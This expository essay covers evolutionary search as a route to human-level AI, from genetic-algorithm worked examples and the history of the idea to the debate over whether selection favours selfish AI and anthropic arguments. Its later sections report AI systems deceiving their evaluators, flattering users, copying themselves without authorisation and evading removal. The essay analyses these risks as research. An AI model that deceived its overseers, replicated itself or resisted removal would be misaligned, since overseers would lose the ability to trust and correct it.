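# Evolutionary search as a route to human-level AI

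## What evolutionary search is and how it became a proposal for building AI

Evolutionary search is a computer procedure that repeatedly varies a population of candidate solutions, scores them and builds the next population from the better ones. Engineers have used it since the 1960s on problems such as shaping airfoils. Natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer, and some researchers have proposed running a comparable process on a computer to produce human-level AI, meaning a system that matches people in virtually all cognitive tasks.

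Evolutionary search is attractive because the builders would not have to understand intelligence first. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) make this case in *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation*, the report of a workshop at the Santa Fe Institute, but they add that natural selection looks simple only if one leaves out the rich biological and ecological setting in which it works.

### The loop, worked by hand

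The simplest version of the procedure, which Mitchell, in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, a textbook of 1996, sets out in detail, runs like this:

1. Create an initial population of candidates, usually at random. Each candidate is a string of symbols, its genotype, which encodes one possible solution.
2. Score every candidate with the fitness function, the rule that gives each one a number.
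3. Draw parents from the population, with better odds for higher scores.
4. Make offspring with variation operators. Crossover cuts two parents at the same place and swaps the pieces; mutation flips an occasional symbol.
5. Replace the old population with the offspring and go back to step 2.

Each pass is called a generation, and Mitchell says a run usually lasts 50 to 500 or more generations. Her example uses four eight-bit strings and a fitness function that counts the ones in each string. The first two populations below are hers, and the third continues her example for one more generation.

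| Start | Score | Generation 1 | Score | Generation 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 00000110 | 2 | 10110000 | 3 | 10111110 | 6 |
| B: 11101110 | 6 | 01101110 | 5 | 01100000 | 2 |
| C: 00100000 | 1 | 00100000 | 1 | 01101110 | 5 |
| D: 00110100 | 3 | 01101110 | 5 | 01101110 | 5 |
| Average | 3.0 | | 3.5 | | 4.5 |

The starting scores add to 12, so each draw picks B with probability 6/12, D with 3/12, A with 2/12 and C with 1/12. Suppose the draws pair B with D, and B with C. B and D swap pieces after the first bit, which gives 10110100 and 01101110. B and C happen not to cross, so their offspring are copies of them. Mutation then flips the sixth bit of the first offspring and the first bit of the copy of B. The average score has risen from 3 to 3.5, although the best string, B, has been lost.

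In the next round, suppose 10110000 pairs with one of the strings that score 5, and two other strings that score 5 form the second pair. Cutting the first pair in the middle and swapping halves gives 10111110, with six ones, and 01100000, with two. The strings in the second pair are identical, so crossing them changes nothing.

All four starting strings end in zero, so crossover can't put a one in the last place. Only mutation can, and at Mitchell's rate of one flip per thousand bits, with four offspring per generation, that happens about once every 250 generations. Selection can spread a useful change quickly, but only after crossover or mutation has produced it.

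A search can also get stuck at a local optimum, a candidate that beats all its near neighbours but isn't the best overall. If the rule gave 10 points to the string of eight zeros, a population that had reached eight ones, worth 8, would be at a local optimum. Any single flip would lower the score to 7, and the better string would be eight flips away.

The fitness function usually scores what a genotype does rather than the string itself. The political scientist Robert Axelrod evolved strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. In Mitchell's description, each strategy was a string of 70 letters, which allows 2⁷⁰ strategies (about 10²¹), and a run tested only 20 strategies in each of 50 generations. Most of the strategies that evolved returned cooperation and punished betrayal. The top scorers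 did better than tit for tat, the winner of Axelrod's earlier tournaments between human-written programs, by exploiting weaknesses in the eight fixed opponents they were scored against, so they might well have done worse against others.

### Gradient descent, and how researchers count the cost

Engineers train most current AI systems by gradient descent instead. These systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes on a value based on the sum. Gradient descent calculates how each weight affects the network's error, then changes all the weights to reduce it. For example, a network might have a single weight *w* and an error of (*w* − 3)². At *w* = 1, the error is 4 and its slope is −4, so increasing *w* will reduce the error. Subtracting a tenth of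 the slope moves *w* to 1.4, and the error falls to 2.56. An evolutionary search starting at *w* = 1 would not use the slope. It might try 0.8 and 1.3, get errors of 4.84 and 2.89, and keep 1.3.

In *An Introduction to Simulated Evolutionary Optimization*, David Fogel (1994) argued that slope-following methods settle into local optima and often cope badly with noise, and that simulated evolution can often outperform them on difficult real-world problems. For neural networks, however, gradient descent, a slope-following method, prevailed. Millhouse and colleagues write that evolutionary algorithms "often take a back seat to gradient descent" and that large neural networks dominate many areas of machine learning. Evolutionary search remains a natural choice where there is no slope to follow, such as when choosing between discrete designs.

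Researchers measure the computation either method uses in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and a computer's speed in FLOP/s (operations per second). Running a simple network with a million weights once takes roughly two million FLOP, because each weight requires one multiplication and one addition. A search that tests 100 such networks on 1,000 inputs each, in each of 500 generations, therefore uses about 10¹⁴ FLOP, nearly all of it to score the networks.

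### Families of evolutionary search, and loops within loops

Several people invented the loop independently, and their names for it are still used, though the boundaries between the methods have blurred. A genetic algorithm works on strings, traditionally of bits, and relies mainly on crossover. An evolution strategy searches over numerical parameters by adding random perturbations. Ingo Rechenberg's original version kept the better of one parent and one offspring, while the versions now common for neural networks average many perturbations, weighted by their scores. Genetic programming evolves computer programs. Neuroevolution evolves the weights or wiring of neural networks, or the rules by which a network continues to learn after it has evolved. *Born to Learn* (Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi, 2017) surveys work on evolving such rules.

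That last branch puts one search inside another, as in nature. The outer loop is evolution, a slow search over designs across generations. The inner loop is the learning each animal does during its lifetime. What an animal learns affects the outer loop only through the number of its offspring, and its genes do not pass on what it learned. Soltoggio and colleagues point out that people master reading, driving and musical instruments, none of which existed while the human brain was evolving. They infer that evolution equipped people with general methods of learning rather than particular skills.

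In *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, Hannun (2021) compares nearly four billion years of evolution with the few years in which a child becomes remarkably intelligent, a ratio of about 10⁹, and concludes that AI research puts too little into the outer loop. The ratio is a weak guide to how much of human intelligence each loop accounts for. Hannun concedes that a year of blind trial and error and a year of learning may not contribute equally, and there is no agreed way to convert between them.

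In a computer, nesting the loops multiplies the computing time, because each candidate must finish its inner loop before it can be scored. If one network takes a day to train, a population of 100 over 500 generations takes 50,000 machine-days, or about 137 years on a single machine.

### From Turing to Holland

The idea of building AI this way dates back to the early years of electronic computers. In a 1948 report, published only after his death, the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search. He included a "genetical or evolutionary search" for a combination of genes, judged by its survival value.

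Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, turned the remark into something like a plan. He doubted that a machine would need more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage to pass for a human in written conversation, but he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, some sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. Turing wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would contain "rather little mechanism", and then educating it.

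Turing did not expect anyone to get the child machine right at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. In present terms, this is an outer loop of redesigning the machine around an inner loop of teaching it.

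Turing also thought an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed up evolution, because survival of the fittest is "a slow method for measuring advantages". The experimenter wouldn't have to wait for random mutations, since someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. This is a bigger departure from Darwin than Turing's tone suggests. As more of the improvement comes from diagnosis instead of selection, the process at some point becomes ordinary engineering described in biological terms.

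The American engineer Lawrence Fogel was the first to make evolved intelligence a sustained research programme. A biography from the American Society for Cybernetics dates the programme to 1961, when Fogel returned to General Dynamics, and contrasts it with the more usual approach of modelling human biology and psychology. Fogel saw intelligent behaviour as the ability to predict one's environment and to turn those predictions into suitable responses for a given goal. He evolved finite-state machines, which have a handful of internal states and use the current state and the incoming symbol to determine an output symbol and the next state. A mutation could add or delete a state, change an output, redirect a transition or change the starting state. He scored each machine by how well it had predicted the next symbol at each point in the sequence so far.

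Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1965), in *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution*, reported results from an IBM 7094. In one test, the evolving machines had to predict the output of another machine, which used four symbols and ran on random input. After 160 predictions they were right 51.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing among four equally likely symbols. When the evolving machines also received the other machine's input, accuracy rose to 80 percent. An irrelevant extra signal lowered it to 40.5 percent, because the search was partly spent on a signal that held no useful information. The three published a book in 1966 with "artificial intelligence" in its title. The experiments showed that random mutation and selection could find real structure in a sequence, but the sequences were very simple, and the results did not indicate how well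 the method would work in more complex environments.

John Holland, at the University of Michigan, had a different purpose when he invented genetic algorithms in the 1960s. He wanted to study adaptation itself, and *Adaptive Computation*, an account of his legacy in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that he regarded their later success on practical problems as a bonus. Holland still included AI in his programme, and named it in the subtitle of his book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, first published in 1975.

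Holland's central idea was that good solutions consist of building blocks, groups of symbols that raise fitness together. Selection multiplies the blocks, and crossover combines them into larger ones. If generally true, this would strengthen the case for evolving a mind, because a very complex design could be assembled from parts that selection had already tested. The early evidence for it was weak. David Fogel cites experiments by Syswerda with a crossover operator that takes each bit at random from either parent, which breaks up the blocks. This operator generally found better solutions, with less computation, than operators that swap whole segments between parents, which should have preserved the blocks.

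Soltoggio and colleagues write that evolved intelligent software "did not occur as easily as initially hoped". They suspect that the early algorithms were too simple and the computing demands too high, but say nobody completely understands the reasons.

By the early 2010s the route was a respectable minority option. In a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, 170 of the 549 people invited took part (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). They were asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked, and 29.0 percent chose evolutionary algorithms or systems. The same share chose whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain into software. Cognitive science came first with 47.9 percent, while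 39.6 percent chose artificial neural networks, 37.3 percent faster hardware and 35.5 percent large datasets.

These figures are little more than a record of opinion. Response rates ranged from 10 percent among members of a Greek AI association to 65 percent among people at two conferences on general AI, who made up 72 of the 170 respondents. Müller and Bostrom called their list of approaches an eclectic mix. The figures have also proved a poor forecast, since most of the later progress came from neural networks, hardware and data together, and the respondents' favourite approach contributed rather little.

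### A strong and a weak form of the proposal

"Evolving AI" can mean two different things. The strong form is to evolve a mind from scratch. Designers supply a simulated environment, some simple starting candidates and a fitness function (or just competition for limited resources), and evolutionary search has to produce everything else, including the ability to learn. Designers can build in more or less at the start. At the minimal end of Hannun's scale, even self-replication has to arise unaided. Building in less imposes fewer mistaken assumptions but uses more computation on behaviour of no interest. Hannun suggests starting with a digital counterpart of the first large multicellular organisms and letting the rules of mutation and inheritance evolve too.

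The weak form uses evolutionary search for part of the work, such as choosing a network's wiring, finding a learning rule or improving a piece of code, while people and gradient descent do the rest. Turing's child machine is closer to the weak form, since his experimenter designs, judges and teaches. Justifying the strong form requires reasons to think that evolving intelligence from start to finish is computationally feasible and that selection would lead to it. The weak form is justified if evolutionary search beats the next best method on its part of the work with the same amount of computation.

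## Evolution inside a computer and competition among organisations

The strong and weak forms of the proposal both concern a method in which a researcher runs selection on candidate programs to obtain intelligence. People often use "evolution" for a different claim too, about competitive pressure among organisations. According to this claim, the companies and states that develop AI fastest or most cheaply tend to displace the rest, and the AI systems that win are the ones that spread, whatever anyone intended. Readers can't tell from the wording alone which of the two a writer means. *DarwinX* (2026), for example, has "natural selection" in its subtitle but describes a laboratory method that breeds the software around a language model according to benchmark scores.

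### What natural selection requires

Writers on both claims usually start from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals in a population must differ (variation). The differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential reproduction). Offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that affected the parents' success (inheritance). Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that these conditions do not specify where the variation comes from or who or what does the selecting. Dog breeding therefore meets them as fully as natural selection in the wild does.

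The Price equation puts the same idea into numbers. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σ xₛ(z′ − z)

The variable z is any measurable trait, z̄ is its average across the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average between generations. Fitness, f, is the rate at which an individual reproduces, and f̄ is the average fitness. The first term on the right measures selection. It is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term measures what changes in transmission. In this term, z′ is the average trait among an individual's offspring, so z′ − z is how far that average differs from the parent's own trait, and xₛ weights each parent by its share of the next generation.

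In the worked example with Mitchell's eight-bit strings, the average score rose from 3 to 3.5. The parents drawn had scores of 6, 3, 6 and 1, an average of 4, so the selection term was +1. Crossover moved ones between strings without changing the average, but mutation removed two ones from the four offspring, so the transmission term was −0.5. If nothing changes in transmission and the trait is fitness, the equation reduces to the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness. For the starting strings that is 3.5/3, or about 1.17, slightly more than the +1 from the actual draws.

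The equation has no term for genes. Any heritable trait that happens to go with success will spread, even if nobody wants it to. The equation therefore applies to both claims and can't be used to decide between them. The claims differ in the inputs to the equation.

| | Evolutionary search | Competitive pressure among organisations |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Candidate programs or network designs | Companies, their practices and the AI systems they deploy |
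| What passes on | Code, weights or a string of symbols | Products, designs and routines, often taken from rivals |
| Who or what selects | A fitness function, usually one that a researcher wrote | Customers, investors, governments and bankruptcy, with nobody in charge of the total |
| Conclusion | Selection can produce human-level AI | The AI systems that spread may serve nobody's intentions |

Either claim can be true while the other is false. If a government laboratory with no rivals evolved a human-level system on a sealed computer, the method would have worked without any competition among organisations. Evolutionary search could also prove to need too much computation to be practical, while companies kept building AI by gradient descent and systems that flattered customers displaced those that didn't. The computation needed to repeat evolution could therefore undermine the first claim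 without affecting the second, and fierce competition between companies is not evidence that variation and selection can produce a mind.

### The argument that selection favours AI over people

An early version of the social claim predates modern AI. *The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004), by the philosopher who later co-ran the survey of AI researchers, argues against the view that evolution tends towards better forms of life. It explores scenarios in which unguided evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being that people care about. Bostrom concluded that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change the fitness function of future intelligent life. "Fitness function" here means whatever leads to success in the world, not a function written by a programmer.

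In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied this kind of reasoning to AI systems directly, and concluded that natural selection favours them over humans. With the steps separated, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. There are many of them, some do better than others, and developers carry features over from one version to the next.
2. Competition makes the selection strong. Companies and governments adopt the most effective agents in order to beat their rivals, and they hand over more and more decisions to them.
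3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, chiefly towards relatives or where others return the favour.
4. Those circumstances will not protect people. Humans are not kin to software, and they will have little to offer in return once AI systems surpass them in every respect.
5. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints. Because software copies itself so much faster than animals breed, this could happen quickly.

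Lewontin's conditions are so undemanding that the first step is easy to accept but adds little support for the conclusion. The argument depends mostly on the second and third steps.

The fourth step looks more like a claim about timing than a general truth. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a human population and an AI population, where AI behaviour affects human population growth and people's responses affect AI population growth. Selection can favour AI that helps people, even when helping lowers its immediate rate of reproduction, because people support it in return. This advantage depends on people directing their support accurately to the systems that help them, and on those systems continuing to need it. It can disappear as AI becomes more autonomous, or as a growing AI population leaves fewer human resources for each system. Even where helpfulness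 survives, selection may favour too little of it for humans to survive. The result is theoretical, but it implies that the variable to watch is how much AI systems depend on people to reproduce.

### Breeding and its limits

Boudry and Friederich dispute the third step. They argue that selection reliably produces selfishness when it is blind, and that Hendrycks shifts from Lewontin's broad definition of natural selection to this narrower kind. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and usually kept animals that attacked people from breeding. That process met all three of Lewontin's conditions but produced roughly the opposite of selfishness. On their account, domestication depends on who controls reproduction. People still decide which AI systems to train, release and discontinue, so AI development looks more like animal breeding than evolution in the wild.

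They argue that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since armies could breed it for lethality, as some owners have bred dogs to fight. They also accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that go feral, meaning that they copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing time and money. Such systems would probably evolve dangerous drives for self-preservation and dominance.

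The biologists Viktor Müller (not the Müller of the survey) and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make nearly the same distinction in their April 2026 paper, *Evolvable AI*. They separate "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. However, they are much less reassured by breeding. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that farmers selected animals for traits that left human control intact, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is the basis of human control over animals.

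Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* with the example of chess computers, which people have selected for playing strength for decades and which are no harder to control now that they outplay every grandmaster. The example is weak because, as he and Friederich themselves point out, a chess program has a narrow goal and no conception of what it is or how people use it, while AI developers have strong incentives to build systems that understand their own situation. Chess computers show that ability in one domain can grow enormously without any wish to dominate, but whether the same holds for general ability remains open.

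A second difficulty is that breeders judge by behaviour. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that this limits how well anyone can test for rare catastrophic failures. Arithmetic supports them, since a failure that occurs once in a million tasks has about a 90 percent chance of never appearing in 100,000 tests. Boudry and Friederich respond to a similar worry about opacity by noting that people bred plants and animals for millennia without knowing how inheritance worked, though they also mention that such breeding sometimes made potatoes poisonous.

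Deception makes the breeder's task even harder. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI which hides its selfishness from its selectors must already be selfish, so the argument is circular unless the trait builds up over many generations without a response from the designers. Harris describes how it could build up, using a model in which AI systems design their own descendants and humans control fitness by deciding how much computing power each lineage gets. If misleading the human evaluators raises a system's fitness beyond what its real ability would earn, selection favours both ability and deception. No system needs a selfish motive at the start, only a heritable tendency to mislead that raises its score. Harris suggests allocating resources by performance on a well-defined computational task, without human judgment. Boudry counters that laboratories retrain models when they notice deceptive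 behaviour, so deception currently lowers fitness, but this is true only of the deception they notice.

### Firms copy, plan and do not reproduce

Other critics accept that competition between firms is fierce but deny that it amounts to natural selection, because firms are unlike organisms. Their least damaging objection is that firms have no offspring. Boudry and Friederich count growth without distinct acts of reproduction, as in empires, as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution, and some theorists would go further. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* treats the number of offspring as only one proxy for fitness, which also depends on survival and on how a unit affects the proportion of similar units in the population. For firms, growth in sales or computing power can take the place of f in the Price equation.

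Copying is a more serious obstacle. Animals inherit from one or two parents, so their lineages form a tree, but a company can borrow a competitor's design within the same generation. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens as lineages mix. In the extreme case where every company instantly adopts the best practice, no differences remain between companies, the covariance is zero, and selection among them stops. Yet the practice has spread because it outperformed the alternatives. Copying can shift the competition from companies to the practices they copy, and a practice that spreads this way may be just as unwelcome.

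Planning changes the process most, because it directs the variation. Random mutation makes small changes, mostly for the worse, whereas engineers make large changes that they expect to work. Harris represents planned design as a one-way walk through an infinite tree of programs and finds that fitness need not rise without further assumptions. In the simplest case each program designs only one successor, so there is no selection, and changes in fitness depend entirely on the designs. Fitness converges on the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every program has a fixed minimum chance of reproducing a locked copy of itself.

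Planning may also make adaptation faster. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three populations after a change in their environment. Individuals in the first have fixed inherited behaviour. Those in the second learn and pass on what they learned. Those in the third also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If learning is effective enough, the third population adapts fastest and the first slowest. But if individuals in the third population test their variants against a mistaken target, more search only brings them to the wrong behaviour sooner. Selection by actual results can eventually correct them, though perhaps slowly. So a company can plan towards any goal, but whether it grows will still depend on the market.

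So the objections refute the literal claim that companies or their AI systems evolve as wild animals do, but not the looser claim that competition can push organisations towards outcomes none of them chose. Boudry and Friederich accept the looser claim, though they doubt that the outcome would be selfish AI.

### Four hard cases

#### A laboratory breeds agents in a sandbox

Selection in a laboratory can be artificial or natural. *Fast Phenotypic and Genetic Changes in Life History and Mortality*, which reports an experiment on guppies, distinguishes the two by how parents are selected. In an artificial selection experiment, the scientist chooses which individuals breed, whereas in a natural selection experiment, the scientist sets one environmental factor and the environment determines which individuals breed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of agents that rewrite their own code, uses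 artificial selection, because human-written coding benchmarks largely determine which agents become parents. Tierra, a digital world in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, relied on natural selection and produced parasites that no one had designed.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran an experiment of the second kind with modern language models. Each population had 20 agents, which all ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent attempted the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. One market fined them 500 for a wrong answer. The other charged one unit for each token (a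 word or fragment of a word) that the agent produced, and did not penalise errors. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it was replaced by a new agent with a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned the payment rule.

Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent in the market where errors cost money. In the market that charged for tokens, average use fell from 309 tokens to 160 and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent, although nothing there penalised right answers. Models tend to get arithmetic right by writing out the steps, so the prompts that saved tokens also produced errors. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens used and accuracy was 0.82. In a control condition where agents disappeared at random, accuracy rose to 67 percent, which was not a statistically significant change.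 The rewording process therefore did not cause the fall in accuracy when tokens cost money.

Accuracy had no price in the experiment, but it covaried with fitness, so selection changed it, as the covariance term of the Price equation describes. Selection was severe. An agent using 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth, and only agents that used 100 tokens or fewer broke even. The experiment is limited evidence about real markets, because Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic already knowing that accuracy and token use were linked, and real customers would soon stop paying for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten. The agents also did not become selfish or more intelligent. The experiment supports part of the social claim, that selection can spread a harmful trait without anyone intending it, but offers little support for evolution as a way to build minds.

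#### A firm relaxes a safety commitment because its rivals advance

A company might promise to pause development if its models become too dangerous, then drop the promise when competitors pull ahead. Its managers might argue that a pause by one company barely slows the field and hands customers to less careful developers, and that a company without leading models has little say over safety standards. These arguments can be sincere, and even correct, while also being convenient for the company.

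The managers looked ahead and changed course without any firm reproducing or dying, so the change belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. Selection would be a separate effect. Suppose three companies have equal sales and two of them have made the promise. If the third doubles its sales over a year while the others' sales stay the same, the promising companies' combined market share falls from two thirds to one half through selection alone. If one of them then abandons its promise, the share held by companies with the promise falls to one quarter. That second drop comes from a decision, though fear of further losses may have caused it.

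The example assumes that caution reduces sales, but in some industries it has increased them. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation, where airlines compete on their safety records. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades under strict regulation. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because a reactor can fail in a few well-understood ways and a general-purpose system can fail in a great many. Whether competition favours caution therefore depends on whether customers, courts or regulators make carelessness expensive.

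#### A company keeps or retires models according to user demand

The three conditions hold fairly well here. Models differ, later versions take over features from earlier ones, and popular models last longer. People do the selecting, but each user is choosing an assistant that is helpful today, with no plan for the line of models as a whole. Darwin called this "unconscious selection", the gradual change in a breed when owners simply keep the animals they like best.

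Müller and colleagues see a danger in having so many selectors, because a developer may select for docility while downstream platforms may favour whatever holds users' attention or evades filters. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding, and that their varied tastes make it less likely that all AI converges on one type, as the variety of dog breeds suggests. His reply counters the prediction that AI will become uniformly power-hungry, but it is weaker where users' tastes agree. If most people prefer a model that agrees with them, the model that flatters will spread without anyone deciding that it should. Unlike a wild population, a company can notice this and correct it, though its model will lose some popularity.

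#### Programs copy themselves

Self-copying software comes closest to evolution without a breeder, but its copies must also vary. If every copy is identical, the covariance in the Price equation is zero however fast the program spreads. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases for this reason, though some viruses alter their own code.

Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly prompted to, and in which language models made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They say that this copying is not yet a result of evolution but could lead to it. Once copies differ in heritable ways, incomplete attempts to eradicate them select for the programs best at evading removal, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees and thinks that self-copying AI will probably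 escape at some point, by accident or through malice. He expects an arms race like the one between malware and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a catastrophe, with well-behaved AI helping to track down the escaped systems. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because human programmers have so far devised most of the new techniques used in malware, and a capable AI system could devise its own.

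Regulators would need a way to tell when a deployed system has gone from copying to evolving. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" with measurable thresholds to existing checks. It would examine the whole system around a model as well as the model itself. This wider scope matters because a model whose weights never change can still evolve through its prompts, as the agents in the simulated market did.

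## Does human evolution show that AI can be evolved?

The main argument that evolutionary search can produce human-level AI is that natural selection has already produced human intelligence. Almost everyone in the debate accepts that human intelligence evolved, but they disagree about what this implies for evolving AI on computers.

### The argument and its two versions

Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, gave an early version of the argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He reasoned that if a device is too hard for human technology to design, people shouldn't expect to find it in nature either, and that if something has evolved, designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task". He compared intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it, and aircraft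 far surpassed these animals within a few decades.

Moravec thought that evolution and technology both handle complexity by building in stages. Suppose a design involves thirty yes-or-no choices. Trying every combination would take 2³⁰ trials, or about a billion. If a designer can test the choices in three stages of ten, 3 × 2¹⁰, or 3,072, trials are enough. This works only if each stage is useful by itself. A half-developed eye helps an animal, but some half-developed versions of a human mind might not. Much of the later dispute is about whether a series of useful intermediate stages led all the way to human intelligence.

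He also thought machines might equal people by the next decade, but they did not. We can know that something is possible without knowing when it will happen.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution produced it, people can produce human-level AI before long, by which he meant within centuries. He concluded that there will be such AI unless a disaster or a decision not to build it prevents it. He supported the second premise by arguing that evolution works without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce intelligence much faster.

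Chalmers saw that a critic could accept all this about evolution and still attribute the result to enormous luck. He therefore added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. A critic who believes the result depended on extraordinary luck must then deny that evolution produced intelligence in that way, and can no longer object to the inference. The change makes the argument tidier, but it gives no reason to think that evolution didn't depend on extraordinary luck.

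Neither Moravec nor Chalmers claimed that engineers would have to copy evolution's method. Chalmers listed artificial evolution as one route among several, alongside brain emulation, direct programming and machine learning. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, therefore split the argument in two. Both versions start from the same premises:

1. Human intelligence is a product of evolution.
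2. If so, human intelligence is "non-hard" to evolve, meaning that evolution does not need extraordinary luck to arrive at it.

The argument from problem difficulty adds two more:

- 3a. If producing human intelligence is non-hard for evolutionary processes, then producing human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
- 4a. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

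It concludes that engineers will produce human-level AI by some method or other. The argument from evolutionary algorithms has a narrower conclusion, that evolutionary search itself will be able to produce it, and replaces 3a and 4a with a single premise:

- 3b. Before long, people will have computers fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, all the optimisation that natural selection did on the way to human intelligence.

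Premise 3a depends on optimism about engineers, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that the evidence for this optimism has to come from outside evolutionary history. They add that someone who was optimistic enough would not need to appeal to evolution, since good enough engineers could solve even problems that were extremely hard for natural selection. The success of neural networks trained by gradient descent has since supplied much of the outside evidence, which makes the broad conclusion easier to believe and less dependent on the evolutionary argument.

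Progress with gradient descent doesn't support the narrower argument, because it doesn't show that evolutionary search would also produce human-level AI. The narrower argument depends on premise 3b, about computing power, which Shulman and Bostrom doubted.

### What an existence proof leaves open

Human intelligence is an existence proof that variation and selection can produce a mind under some conditions. It does not prove that this is the easiest way to produce one, or that anyone has the resources to do it, just as a lottery win does not prove that buying tickets is a good way to raise money.

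In the talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman treats evolution's success as an upper bound on how hard it is to create intelligence. People can plan and use theory, so he expects them to need much less effort than evolution did, though how much less may vary by problem. Some things that people find fairly easy, such as fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, are hard for evolution.

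Moravec's comparison with flight supports the argument from problem difficulty, but gives almost no support to the argument from evolutionary algorithms, which proposes evolving a mind. Aircraft designers overtook nature by abandoning its methods. They built machines with engines and fixed wings instead of breeding birds.

An upper bound is also useful only if it is low enough. The bound is one planet's worth of evolution if Earth's history is typical of planets with life, but if evolving intelligence took extraordinary luck, that amount must be multiplied by the number of planets where evolution failed. Premise 2 is supposed to rule out such luck, but the fact that people exist may not be enough to do so.

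### Why every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved

Shulman and Bostrom describe two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, and human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so human-level intelligence develops on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life.

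The inhabitants of a successful planet would see the same thing in both scenarios. They would look back at their own history and find that evolution had produced them. Planets where it failed have nobody to report the failure. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only places where observers evolved contain anyone to look at the evidence. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under that hypothesis, and "intelligence evolved on our planet" is certain, for anyone able to check, under both. (The universe must be large enough for intelligence to arise somewhere even in the hard scenario, which an infinite universe would be.)

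Echolocation is a useful contrast, because people would be here to ask about it whether or not bats had it. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 percent or on 100 percent of planets like Earth. Finding it on Earth is 100 times as probable under the second hypothesis, so the odds move from even to 100 to 1 in favor of the second. Shulman argues that the same inference looks sensible for echolocation but suspect for intelligence, although an engineer glancing at natural history might treat the two alike.

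### Two assumptions that give opposite answers

How much the selection effect weakens the argument depends on how people should reason from the fact that they are observers, which philosophers have not settled. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), each observer should think of herself as picked by lot from a reference class, which is a chosen group of observers such as humans or evolved intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), observers should also treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist. Below, "the SIA" means the two assumptions together.

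A thought experiment called God's Coin Toss illustrates the difference. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and on tails he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. One of these people knows the set-up and then learns that her room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

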